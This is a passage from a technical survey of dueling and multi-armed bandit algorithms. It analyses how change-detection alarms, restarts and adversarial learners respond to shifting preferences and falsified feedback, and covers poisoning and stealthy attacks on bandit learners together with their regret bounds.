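EXP3 starts with empty totals, so the false results do not bias what it learns. The lasting harm comes from the change of method. In the earlier example, one arm beats each of the other four 60 percent of the time. Without an alarm, SA-MiDEX would need about 7.6 million rounds to eliminate the others. At an average regret of 0.1 per round, total regret would be about 760,000, rising to only about 930,000 with a horizon of 10 billion. After an alarm, the guaranteed upper bound on regret is 2.6 million for the original horizon and 56 million for the longer one. Actual regret may be well below these bounds, but forced exploration continues to the end of the run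 even if one arm is clearly best.

For SA-MiDEX as designed, the attack mostly brings forward an alarm that would probably happen anyway, since errors in the short baseline make a false alarm very likely in this example. A better baseline would remove most false alarms and allow a lower threshold, but a lower threshold is also easier to trigger. With τ at 6.2, dictating between 51 and 178 results would be enough to trigger it. A more sensitive test therefore limits undetected harm but lets an attacker force the switch by dictating fewer results. Auer and Chiang's rule of switching only after many detections increases the number an attacker needs.

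### Restarting instead of switching for good

A false alarm adds much less regret if it only makes the learner start over. Monitored Dueling Bandits, which Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier propose in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, restarts after each alarm. They assume the run consists of M segments, each with its own fixed preference matrix and Condorcet winner, and they measure regret against the current segment's winner instead of one fixed arm.

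The algorithm runs any ordinary dueling bandit learner, interspersed with monitoring comparisons whose recent results it stores in a window for each pair. If the numbers of wins in the older and newer halves of a pair's window differ by more than the threshold, the algorithm clears all the windows and restarts the learner.

One example has five arms, 100 million rounds, and ten segments, and each change moves at least one win probability by 0.2 or more. The recommended settings are then a window of 5,184 results and a threshold of 259 wins, with monitoring in about 3.2 percent of rounds. Filling all the windows takes 1.6 million rounds. With high probability, the algorithm detects each change within half that many rounds, provided every segment lasts at least 3.2 million rounds.

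Monitoring and late detection add regret of order K√(MT log T)/δ, where δ is the smallest change the algorithm must detect. The bound also includes the regret the ordinary learner would have if it restarted at exactly the right times. Choosing the algorithm's settings requires knowing M, T and δ, but an adversary is unlikely to reveal M or δ.

An intruder can trigger this alarm too, with about 260 false results for one pair. But the algorithm cannot raise another alarm until its windows are full again, so in the example the intruder can force at most about 62 restarts, and this maximum grows roughly as √T. The false results never reach the ordinary learner, because the algorithm does not pass monitoring results to it. If the true preferences are fixed and each restart adds regret of order log T, forced restarts add only about √T regret in total, up to logarithmic factors. This estimate follows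 from the algorithm's design rather than from a theorem, because the proofs in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* do not cover such an intruder.

Monitoring adds much less regret when the measure is weak regret, which is zero whenever either of the compared arms is the Condorcet winner. A second algorithm, DETECT, first finds a likely winner and then checks for changes by repeatedly comparing it with each of the other arms in turn. If the likely winner is the Condorcet winner, these comparisons add no weak regret. The added regret then grows as M log T instead of √(MT).

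In simulations with 500 random problems per setting, Monitored Dueling Bandits had lower regret than both an ordinary learner and DEX3.S, Saha and Gupta's method for preferences that change over time. The simulations used abrupt changes of 0.6 in at least one of the winner's probabilities, which are much easier to detect than the small shifts a careful adversary would choose.

Later work tries to avoid needing to know how often preferences change. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) proves that regret cannot, in general, depend only on the number of significant shifts, with harmless ones ignored. It can under strong stochastic transitivity combined with a limit on how far an arm's advantage can grow along a chain of comparisons. For Borda scores, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improves on an earlier bound by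 Saha and Gupta, which required knowing how much preferences would change.

The most recent restart method is for numerical rewards. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary learner, a change detector and scheduled exploration. The detector tries every point where the data could be split into before and after, so it doesn't need a preset window. The method needs no advance knowledge of how many changes there are or how large they are, but its guarantee holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

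Gerogiannis and colleagues also report problems with MASTER, a prominent earlier method that restarts when an ordinary learner's regret bound appears to fail. Its thresholds are so high that it detects nothing over practical horizons, and an error in its regret analysis invalidates the published proof. They test their own method in nine settings, none of which uses pairwise comparisons.

### Learning without an alarm

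Versatile-DB, which achieves Saha and Gaillard's √(KT) bound, does not test for changes. It runs two copies of a bandit algorithm for numerical losses, and each copy picks one of the two arms to compare. The copy whose arm loses the comparison receives a loss of 1, and the other receives 0. Saha and Gaillard prove that the expected regret of the pair against any fixed arm is the average of the two copies' expected regrets against that arm.

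Even when preferences are fixed, each copy faces changing losses, because they depend on which arm the other copy picks, and that changes as the other copy learns. Each copy therefore needs an algorithm that can handle adversarial losses. Saha and Gaillard use the one that Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, developed for numerical losses. It gives arm k the probability

p(k) = c · t / (L(k) − z)²

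in round t. Here L(k) is the arm's estimated total loss, c is a constant, and z is a number below all the totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from balancing low estimated loss against a measure of spread called Tsallis entropy, which keeps the learner from concentrating on one arm too early.

If an arm loses Δ more per round than the best arm, its total loss is about Δt higher after t rounds. The learner then plays it with probability about c/(Δ²t), where c is a constant. Summing over T rounds gives about (log T)/Δ² plays, which is also the number that gives the best logarithmic regret rate for fixed preferences. Because the learner keeps trying inferior arms at a slowly falling rate, it needs no separate comparisons for monitoring.

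The proof gets both rates from one inequality. Up to a constant a, the regret is at most

the sum over all rounds t and arms k of a√(p_t(k)/t).

In any round, the square roots of the K probabilities add up to at most √K, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, so regret is of order √(KT) for any sequence of preferences.

If preferences are fixed and there is a Condorcet winner, the regret R is also equal to the sum of Δ_k · p_t(k) over all rounds and inferior arms. The upper bound can leave out the best arm as well. Writing R as 2R − R, and using the upper bound for 2R and the exact sum for R, makes each term at most

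2a√(p/t) − Δp ≤ a²/(Δt),

whatever the value of p. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so regret is at most of order (log T)/Δ for each inferior arm. Zimmert and Seldin call this a self-bounding argument, because a high regret would require the learner to play inferior arms more often than the upper bound allows.

For five arms and 100 million rounds, Saha and Gaillard's regret bounds are about 89,400 for arbitrary preferences and about 3,500 for fixed preferences in which the winner leads every other arm by 0.1. The argument for the smaller bound also works when preferences change, as long as the same arm always wins by at least a fixed margin. If there is no lasting winner, only the √(KT) bound applies.

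The square in the formula corresponds to the power-½ member of a family of entropies. Zimmert and Seldin show that for any other power, the best settings differ between fixed and adversarial losses. Power 1 gives exponential weights, as in EXP3. A version of EXP3 with extra exploration nearly achieves both rates for numerical losses, but its bound for fixed losses is too high by a factor of log T. Zimmert and Seldin also point out that the older approach of detecting a change and switching permanently adds a logarithmic factor to the regret under adversarial losses and requires knowing the horizon in advance.

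In the paper's experiments, the gaps between arms stayed fixed while the overall level of losses changed. Two common learners, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, had almost linear regret in some of these tests, while the paper's algorithm had logarithmic regret. UCB1 uses the same kind of optimistic estimate as RUCB, so changes that leave the best arm the same can still mislead a learner of this type.

Versatile-DB has no alarm for an adversary to trigger, and an amount C of feedback corruption adds at most 2C to its regret bound. But it cannot replace SA-MiDEX for an operator who wants the Borda winner. When the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, as in the three-arm matrix described at the start, Versatile-DB would settle on the Condorcet winner, and its Borda regret would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

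## Changes the learner does not observe

Versatile-DB never completely stops trying inferior arms, but once elimination has left SA-MiDEX with a single candidate, it tries other arms only in a few monitoring comparisons. In all other rounds it plays the remaining arm against itself, which reveals nothing about users' preferences. A cumulative-deviation test measures changes in preferences only in the comparisons the learner makes, while regret accrues in every round.

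By the square-root law, an adversary can shift the results of a pair that the learner compares m times by about 1/√m per comparison without detection. A preference shift also applies in the rounds when the learner does not compare the pair, so the undetected harm over T rounds can reach about

T × (1/√m) = T/√m.

The table gives this quantity for a horizon of 100 million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

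| Comparisons of the pair, m | Undetected harm, T/√m | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| T (every round) | √T | 10,000 |
| T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 215,000 |
| √T | T^(3/4) | 1 million |
| (log T)² | T/log T | 5.4 million |
| log T | T/√(log T) | 23 million |

Undetected harm grows like √T only if the learner keeps comparing the pair in a fixed share of rounds. If the number of comparisons grows logarithmically with T, the harm is almost proportional to T.

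A learner often needs far fewer than T comparisons to detect the changes that matter. If an arm trails the best one by a gap g, any improvement smaller than g still leaves it worse than the best arm. The learner therefore only has to notice larger improvements, which takes about 1/g² comparisons.

Changes the learner does not observe cause regret only when the preferences themselves shift. Corrupted feedback has no effect if the learner never receives it, and a learner that has settled on the truly best arm incurs no further regret. An attacker who corrupts feedback must therefore act while the learner is still comparing different arms.

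### A change that SA-MiDEX misses

One example has five arms and 100 million rounds. In the first half, arm 1 beats every other arm with certainty, and the other four are evenly matched with each other. At the halfway point, arm 1 starts losing to every other arm and arm 2 starts beating every other arm. Arms 3, 4 and 5 remain evenly matched with each other.

| | Borda score, first half | Borda score, second half | Average |
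|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Arms 3, 4 and 5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

SA-MiDEX performs well in the first half. Arm 1 leads by 0.625, so the elimination rule needs about 60,600 rounds per arm, and the learner settles on arm 1 by about round 310,000. By then it has compared each ordered pair about 15,000 times. False alarms, which spoil its performance when elimination takes longer, are not a concern here because the threshold is still about seven standard deviations away from honest results, even allowing for error in the baseline.

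After the change, the learner keeps playing arm 1, now the worst arm, against itself. Its only source of information is monitoring, which it carries out in round t with probability K log t / t. Adding these probabilities over the second half gives

K · log 2 · (log T − ½ log 2) ≈ 62.6

monitoring comparisons in 50 million rounds. They are spread over 25 ordered pairs, counting arms paired with themselves, so each pair gets about 2.5.

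The detection threshold is lowest after a single comparison, at 49.6 wins. For a pair already compared 15,000 times, it is about 3,080 wins. Even if every new result contradicts the baseline, the learner needs about 3,400 more comparisons of that pair to raise an alarm, because the threshold rises as results come in. The chance of this happening is effectively zero.

Against arm 2, the best arm in hindsight, the learner gains 0.625 per round in the first half and loses 1 per round in the second. Its regret is therefore

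0.5T − 0.3125T = 0.1875T,

or 18.75 million, plus about 150,000 from the rounds before it settled. With constants of one, the two terms in the regret bound that Akash and colleagues state come to 224,000 and 432,000, for a total of 656,000. Using the larger explicit constants given earlier, the total is about 3.8 million.

The adversary in this example is as weak as the theorem allows. It makes one change, chosen in advance, and does not need to know the learner's random choices. If the favored arm in each one-sided match wins 90% of the time instead of always, the learner still settles on arm 1 without a false alarm, and its regret is 15 million.

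An earlier change causes more regret. If preferences change just after the learner settles, regret exceeds 99 million, almost the maximum possible, even though monitoring then provides about 18 comparisons per pair. If the change comes after about 62 percent of the run, arm 1 is still the best single arm overall, so regret stays small even though the learner plays the worst arm for the rest of the run.

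In the proofs, the test applies only to pairs of different arms, so playing arm 1 against itself cannot raise an alarm. The pseudocode does not exclude such pairs and, read literally, records a win in every round of self-play. With a baseline of one half for these pairs, the learner would raise a false alarm about 2,560 rounds after settling on any arm. It would then catch the change in the example by accident, but its guarantee for fixed preferences would no longer hold.

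### Why a longer horizon does not help

Bounds of this kind describe long runs, so a failure at one horizon might only mean that the constants are too small. Here the failure persists at every horizon. In the second half, each ordered pair gets about

0.69 log T / K

monitoring comparisons. To raise an alarm, n results that all contradict a baseline of 0 or 1 must exceed τ√n, where τ is the multiplier in the detection threshold. This requires more than τ² results, which is at least 32 log T for the recommended settings. Both quantities grow as log T, so with five arms the learner always makes at least 230 times too few comparisons. This calculation favors the learner, because it ignores the comparisons made before the change, which raise the threshold.

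| Horizon T | Monitoring comparisons per pair after the change | Comparisons needed for an alarm | Regret, 0.1875T | Stated terms, constants of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.9 | 2,600 | 187,500 | 39,700 |
| 100 million | 2.5 | 3,400 | 18.75 million | 656,000 |
| 10 billion | 3.1 | 4,200 | 1.875 billion | 11.8 million |

The ratio of actual regret to the bound's stated terms rises from about 5 to about 160, so no choice of constants can make the bound hold.

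The error is in the part of the proof that covers runs without an alarm. Akash and colleagues use the sum of the thresholds to bound regret over all rounds, but the thresholds limit only deviations in comparisons that the learner made. In the example, the comparisons made after the change deviate from the baseline by about 28 wins in total, while the learner loses 50 million points to arm 2 over the same period.

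The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version of the paper keeps the same algorithm, threshold, monitoring rate and adversarial theorem, so the counterexample applies to it too. But Akash and colleagues revise their claims about how close their Borda bounds are to optimal. In their lower bound for fixed preferences, each inferior arm now contributes log T divided by its gap, instead of by the square of its gap.

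### How much exploration detection requires

Auer and Chiang prove that if a learner with numerical rewards explores too little, an adversary can time a change so that the learner sometimes misses it for a long time. The theorem covers any learner whose regret under fixed rewards is at most C(log T)^β for some β below 2, whether or not it uses a detection test.

The construction has two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of ½. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise, so each play of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the regret. A learner with regret of at most C(log T)^β can therefore play arm 2 at most 8C(log T)^β times on average.

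The adversary divides the run into phases, each three times as long as the one before. The first lasts T^α rounds for some α below 1, so there are on the order of log T phases. The learner plays arm 2 only O((log T)^β) times in the whole run, so in at least one phase it plays arm 2 only O((log T)^(β−1)) times. The adversary can identify this phase in advance from the learner's algorithm. At the start of this phase, the adversary raises arm 2's success probability from 3/8 to 5/8 and leaves it there.

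The learner may now miss the change by chance. If it plays arm 2 ten times in the phase, it has a 13 percent chance of seeing four or fewer successes, close to the average of 3.75 at the old probability. With m plays, the chance that the arm looks no better than before falls roughly as exp(−0.13m). If m is of order (log T)^(β−1) with β below 2, this chance shrinks more slowly than any power of T. If m is a large enough multiple of log T, the chance falls below 1/T and becomes negligible. Playing arm 2 that often in each of about log T phases requires on the order of (log T)² exploratory plays.

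Tripling the phase lengths ensures that a miss is costly. All the earlier phases together last less than half as long as the chosen one. The learner's earlier lead over arm 2 can therefore cancel at most half of what it loses by missing the change. The theorem states that, for any α below 1, any positive ε and a long enough horizon, regret is at least

T^α/8 − 4√(T log T)

with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T². The subtracted terms allow for the randomness of the rewards. The result is about very long runs: with 100 million rounds and α = 0.75, the expression for regret is still negative.

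The same argument applies to comparisons of two arms. Each comparison between them adds regret in proportion to their gap, so a learner with low regret can make only a few.

SA-MiDEX makes on the order of K(log T)² monitoring comparisons over the whole run, which puts it on the boundary of the theorem. That is the right order of growth, but far too few comparisons for its high threshold. In the example above, it would need more than 2,000 times as many to raise an alarm before the run ends, partly because monitoring before the change also raises the threshold.

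### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The adversary in this construction is oblivious, since it plans the change before the run. By the theorem, such an adversary sometimes causes large regret, but average regret can still be low. When the learner notices the change promptly and switches arms, its regret is negative, which can cancel the rare large regret in the average.

An adaptive adversary can remove that gain by making the same change but counting how often the learner plays arm 2 in the chosen phase. If the count exceeds four times the bound on the average number of plays, the adversary restores arm 2's original success probability for the rest of the run. The learner then gets almost no benefit from the change even if it explores enough to notice it, and it still loses if it explores too little.

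Suppose a run of 100 million rounds has phases of 1, 3, 9 and 27 million rounds, followed by an incomplete one, and the adversary chooses the 27-million-round phase. In 10 percent of runs, the learner misses the change and corrects itself when the phase ends. In the other 90 percent, it notices the change almost immediately. The table gives the average regret, ignoring random variation in rewards.

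| Adversary and benchmark | Change missed | Change noticed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, against arm 2 | 1.75 million | −1.625 million | −1.29 million |
| Adaptive, against arm 1 | −7.5 million | 0 | −750,000 |
| Adaptive, against arm 2 | 1.75 million | −12.5 million | −11.1 million |
| Adaptive, against the best arm of each run | 1.75 million | 0 | 175,000 |

With the adaptive adversary, the regret depends on whether the best arm is chosen before or after averaging over runs. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the single arm that did best on average over all runs, and is −750,000 here. Expected regret is 175,000, because it uses the best arm in each run and then averages the results. Auer and Chiang prove that, against their adaptive adversary, expected regret is at least T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T). Since α can be close to 1 and ε close to 0, this lower bound can be nearly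 linear in T.

The two measures agree when an oblivious adversary fixes the rewards in advance, because the best arm is then the same in every run. SA-MiDEX's theorem concerns this easier case, and the counterexample works without an adaptive adversary.

SAO, the earlier learner of Bubeck and Slivkins, explores enough to avoid the lower bound. According to *Unifying the stochastic and the adversarial Bandits with Knapsack* (2018), SAO must know the horizon, and it switches permanently to EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3, if the rewards do not seem stochastic. EXP3.P keeps regret near √(KT) with high probability, even against adaptive adversaries. SAO's regret is of order (log T)² under fixed rewards and √T, up to logarithmic factors, against adaptive adversaries. Auer and Chiang thus show that SAO could not reduce the power of the logarithm below 2 without losing its adversarial guarantee.

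### SAPO's repeated weak tests

Auer and Chiang's learner, SAPO, aims for low pseudo-regret instead, which allows it to explore less. Because its individual tests are unreliable, it switches permanently to EXP3.P only after many detections, and it relies on earlier gains to offset the losses from the delay.

At first all arms are active, and the learner chooses among them at random. It evicts an arm once the arm's average reward is clearly below the best lower confidence bound, a reward level that the data show at least one arm reaches. It then freezes that average, estimates the arm's gap, g, and tests the arm in a series of phases.

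The first phase lasts 1,300K/g² rounds. In a phase of length L, the learner plays the evicted arm in each round with probability

1,300 / (g²L).

A full phase therefore contains about 1,300/g² plays of the arm, however long the phase lasts. With five arms and an estimated gap g of 0.6, the first phase lasts about 18,000 rounds and includes about 3,600 plays of the arm. An arm with half that gap gets four times as many plays.

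The learner records a detection if the arm's reward over any stretch up to the current round exceeds what the frozen average predicts by a tenth of the gap for each play expected in the full phase. In the example, that is 217 points. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the phase ends without a detection, the next one is twice as long, so the learner plays the arm half as often.
- If there is a detection, the phase ends immediately and the next one is half as long, though never shorter than the first.

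Doubling is safe because a quiet phase usually means that the evicted arm really did perform badly. The frozen average is at least g below the best lower confidence bound, so an arm that keeps to it falls behind by at least g per round. The arm could improve undetected, but with a miss rate of at most 1/25, its expected excess over the frozen average in a phase is at most

(0.2gL + 1) / (1 − 1/25),

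or about 0.21gL. A full phase without a detection therefore leaves the learner ahead of the arm by roughly 0.79gL. In the next phase, which is twice as long, the arm can gain at most about 0.42gL on average, so the lead covers it.

After a detection, the learner has a smaller lead to draw on, and shortening the next phase limits the possible loss. Auer and Chiang work backward from the last phase to show that the total expected loss to an evicted arm is of order K log(T/δ)/g, where δ is the failure probability. Because the learner needs many plays to evict an arm with a small gap, this total stays below order K√(T log(T/δ)).

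With δ of order 1/T, SAPO's pseudo-regret is of order log T/Δ for each inferior arm when rewards are fixed, where Δ is the arm's true gap. Against any adversary, including adaptive ones, it is of order K√(T log T). According to the SAPO paper, a sharper analysis would replace K by √K. The first bound is optimal up to constants, and the second is within a logarithmic factor of optimal for a fixed number of arms.

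The constants are large. With a horizon of T = 100 million and δ = 1/T, the learner switches only after 553 detections. In a numerical version of the counterexample where each arm's reward is its Borda score, SAPO would take about 28 million rounds to evict the four inferior arms, and SA-MiDEX about 300,000.

The learner would nevertheless detect the fall in arm 1's reward, because it observes that reward whenever it plays the arm and checks whether each active arm's average reward stays within its earlier confidence bounds. When arm 1's reward drops from 1 to 0 at the halfway point, its average leaves those bounds after about 390,000 rounds. SA-MiDEX gets no such signal in 50 million rounds.

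### What a version for comparisons would have to prove

The analysis of SAPO splits regret against an arm i into three sums. Two compare i's reward with the best lower confidence bound, one over the rounds when i is active and the other over the rounds after its eviction. The third compares that bound with the reward the learner received. Auer and Chiang note that the learner can observe this third sum, and SAPO switches if it becomes too large. A dueling learner that plays one arm against itself has no observable substitute for this sum.

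For Borda scores, an evicted arm can be tested by comparing it with random opponents. Each result behaves like a numerical reward whose average is the arm's current Borda score, so the same number of plays per phase is enough. However, each test adds more regret because the random opponent is usually an inferior arm too. For a small gap g, the total regret from testing an arm is of order log T/g² instead of log T/g.

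The learner also has to test its favorite against random opponents. In the counterexample, testing arm 1 on the same schedule as an evicted arm with an estimated gap of 0.6 would take about 45,000 comparisons over the whole run. If preferences never changed, these comparisons would add about 14,000 to the regret. They would be more than enough to reveal a fall from 1 to 0.

Small changes are harder to handle. The favorite's score might fall while an evicted arm's score rises, each by slightly less than its own test can detect. A proof would have to show that the learner's earlier lead covers both losses together, including the delay while it collects enough detections to switch. That lead is also uncertain because the learner estimates its favorite's score from a small sample instead of observing it in every round.

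Near ties are another difficulty, and they can give SA-MiDEX high regret even when preferences are fixed. With numerical rewards, a learner that cannot separate two good arms loses little by playing both. But a dueling learner would have to stop comparing them with random opponents after about T^(2/3) rounds and settle on one arm. With fixed preferences, the difference between the two arms is then about T^(−1/3), which adds at most order T^(2/3) to the regret. If preferences change, the learner must keep monitoring closely enough to notice when the difference grows.

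A cruder fix is to monitor at a constant rate of one round in every T^(1/3). This rate balances the regret from monitoring against the undetected harm T/√m, since both are then of order T^(2/3) for a fixed number of arms. In the counterexample with 100 million rounds, SA-MiDEX's test would still take about 44 million rounds to raise an alarm. With 10 billion rounds, it would take about 520 million, soon enough for the learner's gains in the first half to offset the loss. But monitoring would add regret of order T^(2/3) even if preferences never changed, so the learner would lose its logarithmic regret guarantee.

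Condorcet regret makes the problem easier. When the learner plays its favorite a against itself, its regret against another arm i in that round is P_t(i,a) − ½. A single comparison of i with a measures this regret directly and can show either a fall in a or a rise in i, so the learner does not need to test a separately. The comparison adds regret proportional to the gap between the two arms.

A learner can also get both kinds of guarantee for Borda winners without switching. Hu et al. use follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of methods that includes exponential weights and the algorithm inside Versatile-DB. Under adversarial preferences, their learner's regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Under fixed preferences, it is of order K(log T)² divided by the square of the smallest gap.

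## Tampering that starts with the first comparison

A learner that explored more would detect the changes described so far. Exploration does not help against an intruder who falsifies results at the same rate from the first comparison to the last, because there is no change to detect. Only feedback corruption can do harm when it is present from the start, since a preference shift completed before the first round adds no regret.

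### Two situations with identical data

In the film service described earlier, users choose film A over film B 60 percent of the time, but an intruder makes B win 60 percent of the reported comparisons. In a second service without an intruder, users choose B 60 percent of the time. Each report in either service therefore has an independent 60 percent chance of favoring B. The learner picks its next pair using only earlier reports and its own random choices, so every possible run has the same probability in both services. The divergence between them is zero, and every test has α + β = 1, however much data it uses.

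No learner can have low regret in both services. Playing B against itself adds 0.1 to the regret per round in the first and nothing in the second. Playing A against itself does the reverse, and comparing A with B adds 0.05 in each. The two regrets therefore add up to 0.1 per round, so every learner has a regret of at least 0.05T in one of the services. A learner that has low regret in the honest service has a regret of nearly 0.1T in the other.

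The intruder may need very few false reports. In the honest service, each comparison of A with B adds 0.05 to the regret, so a learner with an expected regret of R makes at most 20R such comparisons on average. The intruder reverses a fifth of them, which is at most 4R false reports on average. If R grows as log T, the expected number of false reports grows no faster than log T.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for numerical rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker reports a reward of zero whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target. For any learner with logarithmic regret, the attack needs on the order of (K − 1) log T/μ² false rewards, where μ is the target's true average. The paper also proves that UCB, a standard optimistic learner, cannot be misled with much less corruption.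 Once t is large enough, UCB has played every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. Corruption that grows more slowly than log T therefore leaves its regret sublinear.

In the attack on RUCB, the target also wins its reported comparisons at a fixed false rate from the start. Lyu and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to know the true preferences.

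### Why a test for change stays silent

A guarantee against false alarms also means that the test will miss tampering that is consistent from the first comparison. The false-alarm proof of Akash and colleagues assumes a fixed win probability but doesn't require it to reflect what users want, so the proof also holds when that probability is false.

Suppose SA-MiDEX runs for 100 million rounds and the preferences stay as they were in the first half of the earlier counterexample, where arm 1 always beats the other four arms. From the first round, an intruder swaps arms 1 and 2 in the reports. SA-MiDEX then settles on arm 2 as quickly as it settled on arm 1 before. Arm 2's true Borda score is 0.625 lower than arm 1's, so the regret is about 62 million. The intruder needs about 120,000 false reports to cause this.

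The intruder could even stop at that point, because too few monitoring comparisons remain to trigger an alarm. If an alarm went off earlier, the learner would switch to EXP3, which would learn from the same false reports as long as the intruder kept supplying them.

Some deceptions do involve a change. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the deceiver first makes an arm attractive to an optimistic learner and later lets its average reward fall. According to the paper, a test for change can catch this if the fall is large enough. Such a test can't catch an intruder who lies from the first comparison and never stops, because there is no change to detect.

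An adversary faces a harder task when its victim already knows what honest data look like. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have trained in an untampered environment before an adversary starts falsifying their observations. The paper calls an attack perfectly illusory if it leaves the distribution of everything the agent observes unchanged.

In their example, the environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent acts on the state it is shown. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the agent's expected return from 1 to 0, but this also swaps how often the two states appear, which makes the attack detectable. The undetectable attacker always shows the wrong state when the true state is the first, and does so half the time when it is the second. Each state then appears as often as it would without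 the attack, and the agent's expected return is 1/6.

That trick works because the agent's best action depends on a hidden state that varies. A dueling learner with fixed preferences has no such state. If its operator knew the true preference matrix, reports that matched the matrix would lead the learner to the best arm. Consistently false reports succeed only because the operator does not know the matrix, which is also why the operator needs a learner.

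### A limit on the share of false reports

The harm is smaller if the intruder controls only a small share of the results. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study numerical rewards of which a share ε may come from any source. Arms of similar quality then cannot be told apart, even with unlimited data. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, false ones can move an arm's average by at most ε, so larger differences between arms can still be detected.

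How far an adversary can move the average depends on whether it can choose which results to change. Suppose arm A truly wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B. By the threshold given earlier, an adversary who controls a random share of the results needs a sixth of them to bring A down to 50 percent. An adversary who can pick out A's wins needs to change only a tenth of all results. Altschuler and colleagues call this stronger type malicious.

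Suppose an operator knows that at most a share ε of each pair's results is false. The reported Condorcet winner, if there is one, then loses to the best arm by a true margin of at most ε. Playing it for all T rounds adds at most εT to the regret, which is still linear in T. The limit has to apply to each pair, not just to the run as a whole. In the SA-MiDEX example, false reports affect about 0.1 percent of rounds but make up more than a third of the results the learner used to choose its arm.

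### Confidence intervals that must overlap

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) says that earlier work on attacks against bandits did not account for the possibility that the learner runs a detection test. It proposes such a test for numerical rewards and examines which attacks can evade it.

The learner tracks each arm's average reward. After n rewards, it puts an interval around the average that extends on either side by

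β(n) = √[(2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/(3δ))],

where σ is the noise scale and δ is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. It raises an alarm if the intervals it has computed for one arm at different times have no point in common. With honest rewards, the chance is at least 1 − δ that every interval for every arm contains that arm's true average. The intervals for an arm then all share that point, so the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most δ.

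This design avoids SA-MiDEX's problem with its baseline. An early average is unreliable, but its interval is wide enough to account for the error, and later data do not magnify it.

Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if, whatever the true rewards are, the test detects it with probability at most δ. This is the same limit that the test guarantees for false alarms on honest data. The definition covers only this test, so another test might still catch a stealthy attack.

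### The first reward decides

The attacked learner is UCB1, which starts by playing each arm once. The attacker sees which arm the learner has played and can change that arm's reward by any amount. The attack succeeds if the learner plays the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T.

The attack's success depends on the first reward, which comes from arm 1. To stay undetected, the attacker must keep every later interval for arm 1 overlapping the first one, so it cannot push the arm's average more than β(1) + β(n) below that first reward. As n grows, β(n) shrinks to zero, and the lowest average the attacker can maintain approaches the first reward minus β(1). If that limit is above the target's true average, UCB1 keeps returning to arm 1. Wang and colleagues prove that an undetected attack then fails with high probability.

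If the first reward is lower than that, they give an attack that succeeds with high probability:

- It leaves arm 1's first reward alone, then holds the arm's average at the lowest value the test permits.
- It lowers the first reward of each remaining non-target arm to at least 2β(1) + 2β(1,η) below arm 1's, and subtracts the same amount from all that arm's later rewards. Here β(1,η) is the same half-width calculated for the attacker's own failure probability η.

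The attacker's total change and the number of times UCB1 plays other arms both grow as log T. The same dividing line applies to ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average and sometimes picks one at random.

The second part of the attack subtracts a constant from an arm's rewards. This moves all of the arm's intervals together, so they overlap exactly as honest ones would. The attacker cannot safely do this to arm 1 because it has nothing to compare the first reward with when that reward arrives. Rewards in this model have no fixed range, so no constant is certain to be large enough. An attacker who knew roughly how large rewards are could safely subtract a constant from arm 1 as well.

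A different test, one that checks the variability of rewards, would soon detect the attack on arm 1. The attack holds that arm's average at an exact value, so the first reward determines every later one and the later rewards have no noise.

The result does not extend to every learner. Wang and colleagues construct a learner that plays each inferior arm only about log T times on honest data, but that a stealthy attack can almost always mislead. For learners like UCB1, which choose arms with little randomness, they prove that an undetected attack fails if the first reward exceeds the target's average by more than 2β(1).

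Their simulations used normally distributed rewards with a noise scale of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They ran 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and 30 arms for 20,000 rounds, with 20 repetitions each. The test usually detected the attack of Jun, Li and colleagues, which lowers rewards much more abruptly, but it did not detect the new attack before the end of the run.

In these simulations, the true gap between arm 1 and the target was half of β(1), equal to it, or twice as large. At twice β(1), the theory predicts that the attack will rarely make the learner favor the target, so an attack that goes undetected may still have failed. The simulations stopped counting plays of the target once the test detected an attack, so they do not show how well a learner would recover, a question the paper leaves open.

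### Wins and losses

Neither half of this result carries over directly to pairwise comparisons. Each comparison's outcome is 0 or 1, so its noise scale is at most ½. With ten arms and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, that gives a β(1) of 1.80, which makes the first interval wider than the range of possible outcomes. The first outcome can exceed the target's average by at most 1, so the condition under which stealthy attacks fail never holds. This remains true with only two arms unless the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of nearly 90 percent.

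The published attack is also impossible. With η also at 5 percent, it requires first results about 7.2 below arm 1's, but a loss in a pairwise comparison can't be reported as a number as low as −7.

Less extreme tampering is enough. The proof that bounds the overlap test's false-alarm probability also shows that the test detects the fixed-rate reports in the attack on RUCB with probability at most δ. That attack is therefore stealthy by Wang and colleagues' definition, whatever the first result is.

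Less consistent tampering could also escape detection. In the example with 500,000 rounds and a forced win rate of 95 percent, each rival drops out after at most 108 comparisons with the target, but the overlap test needs about 110 results before any sequence of wins and losses can trigger it. If the operator tests all 45 pairs instead of ten arms, the intervals must be even wider.

### Later attacks

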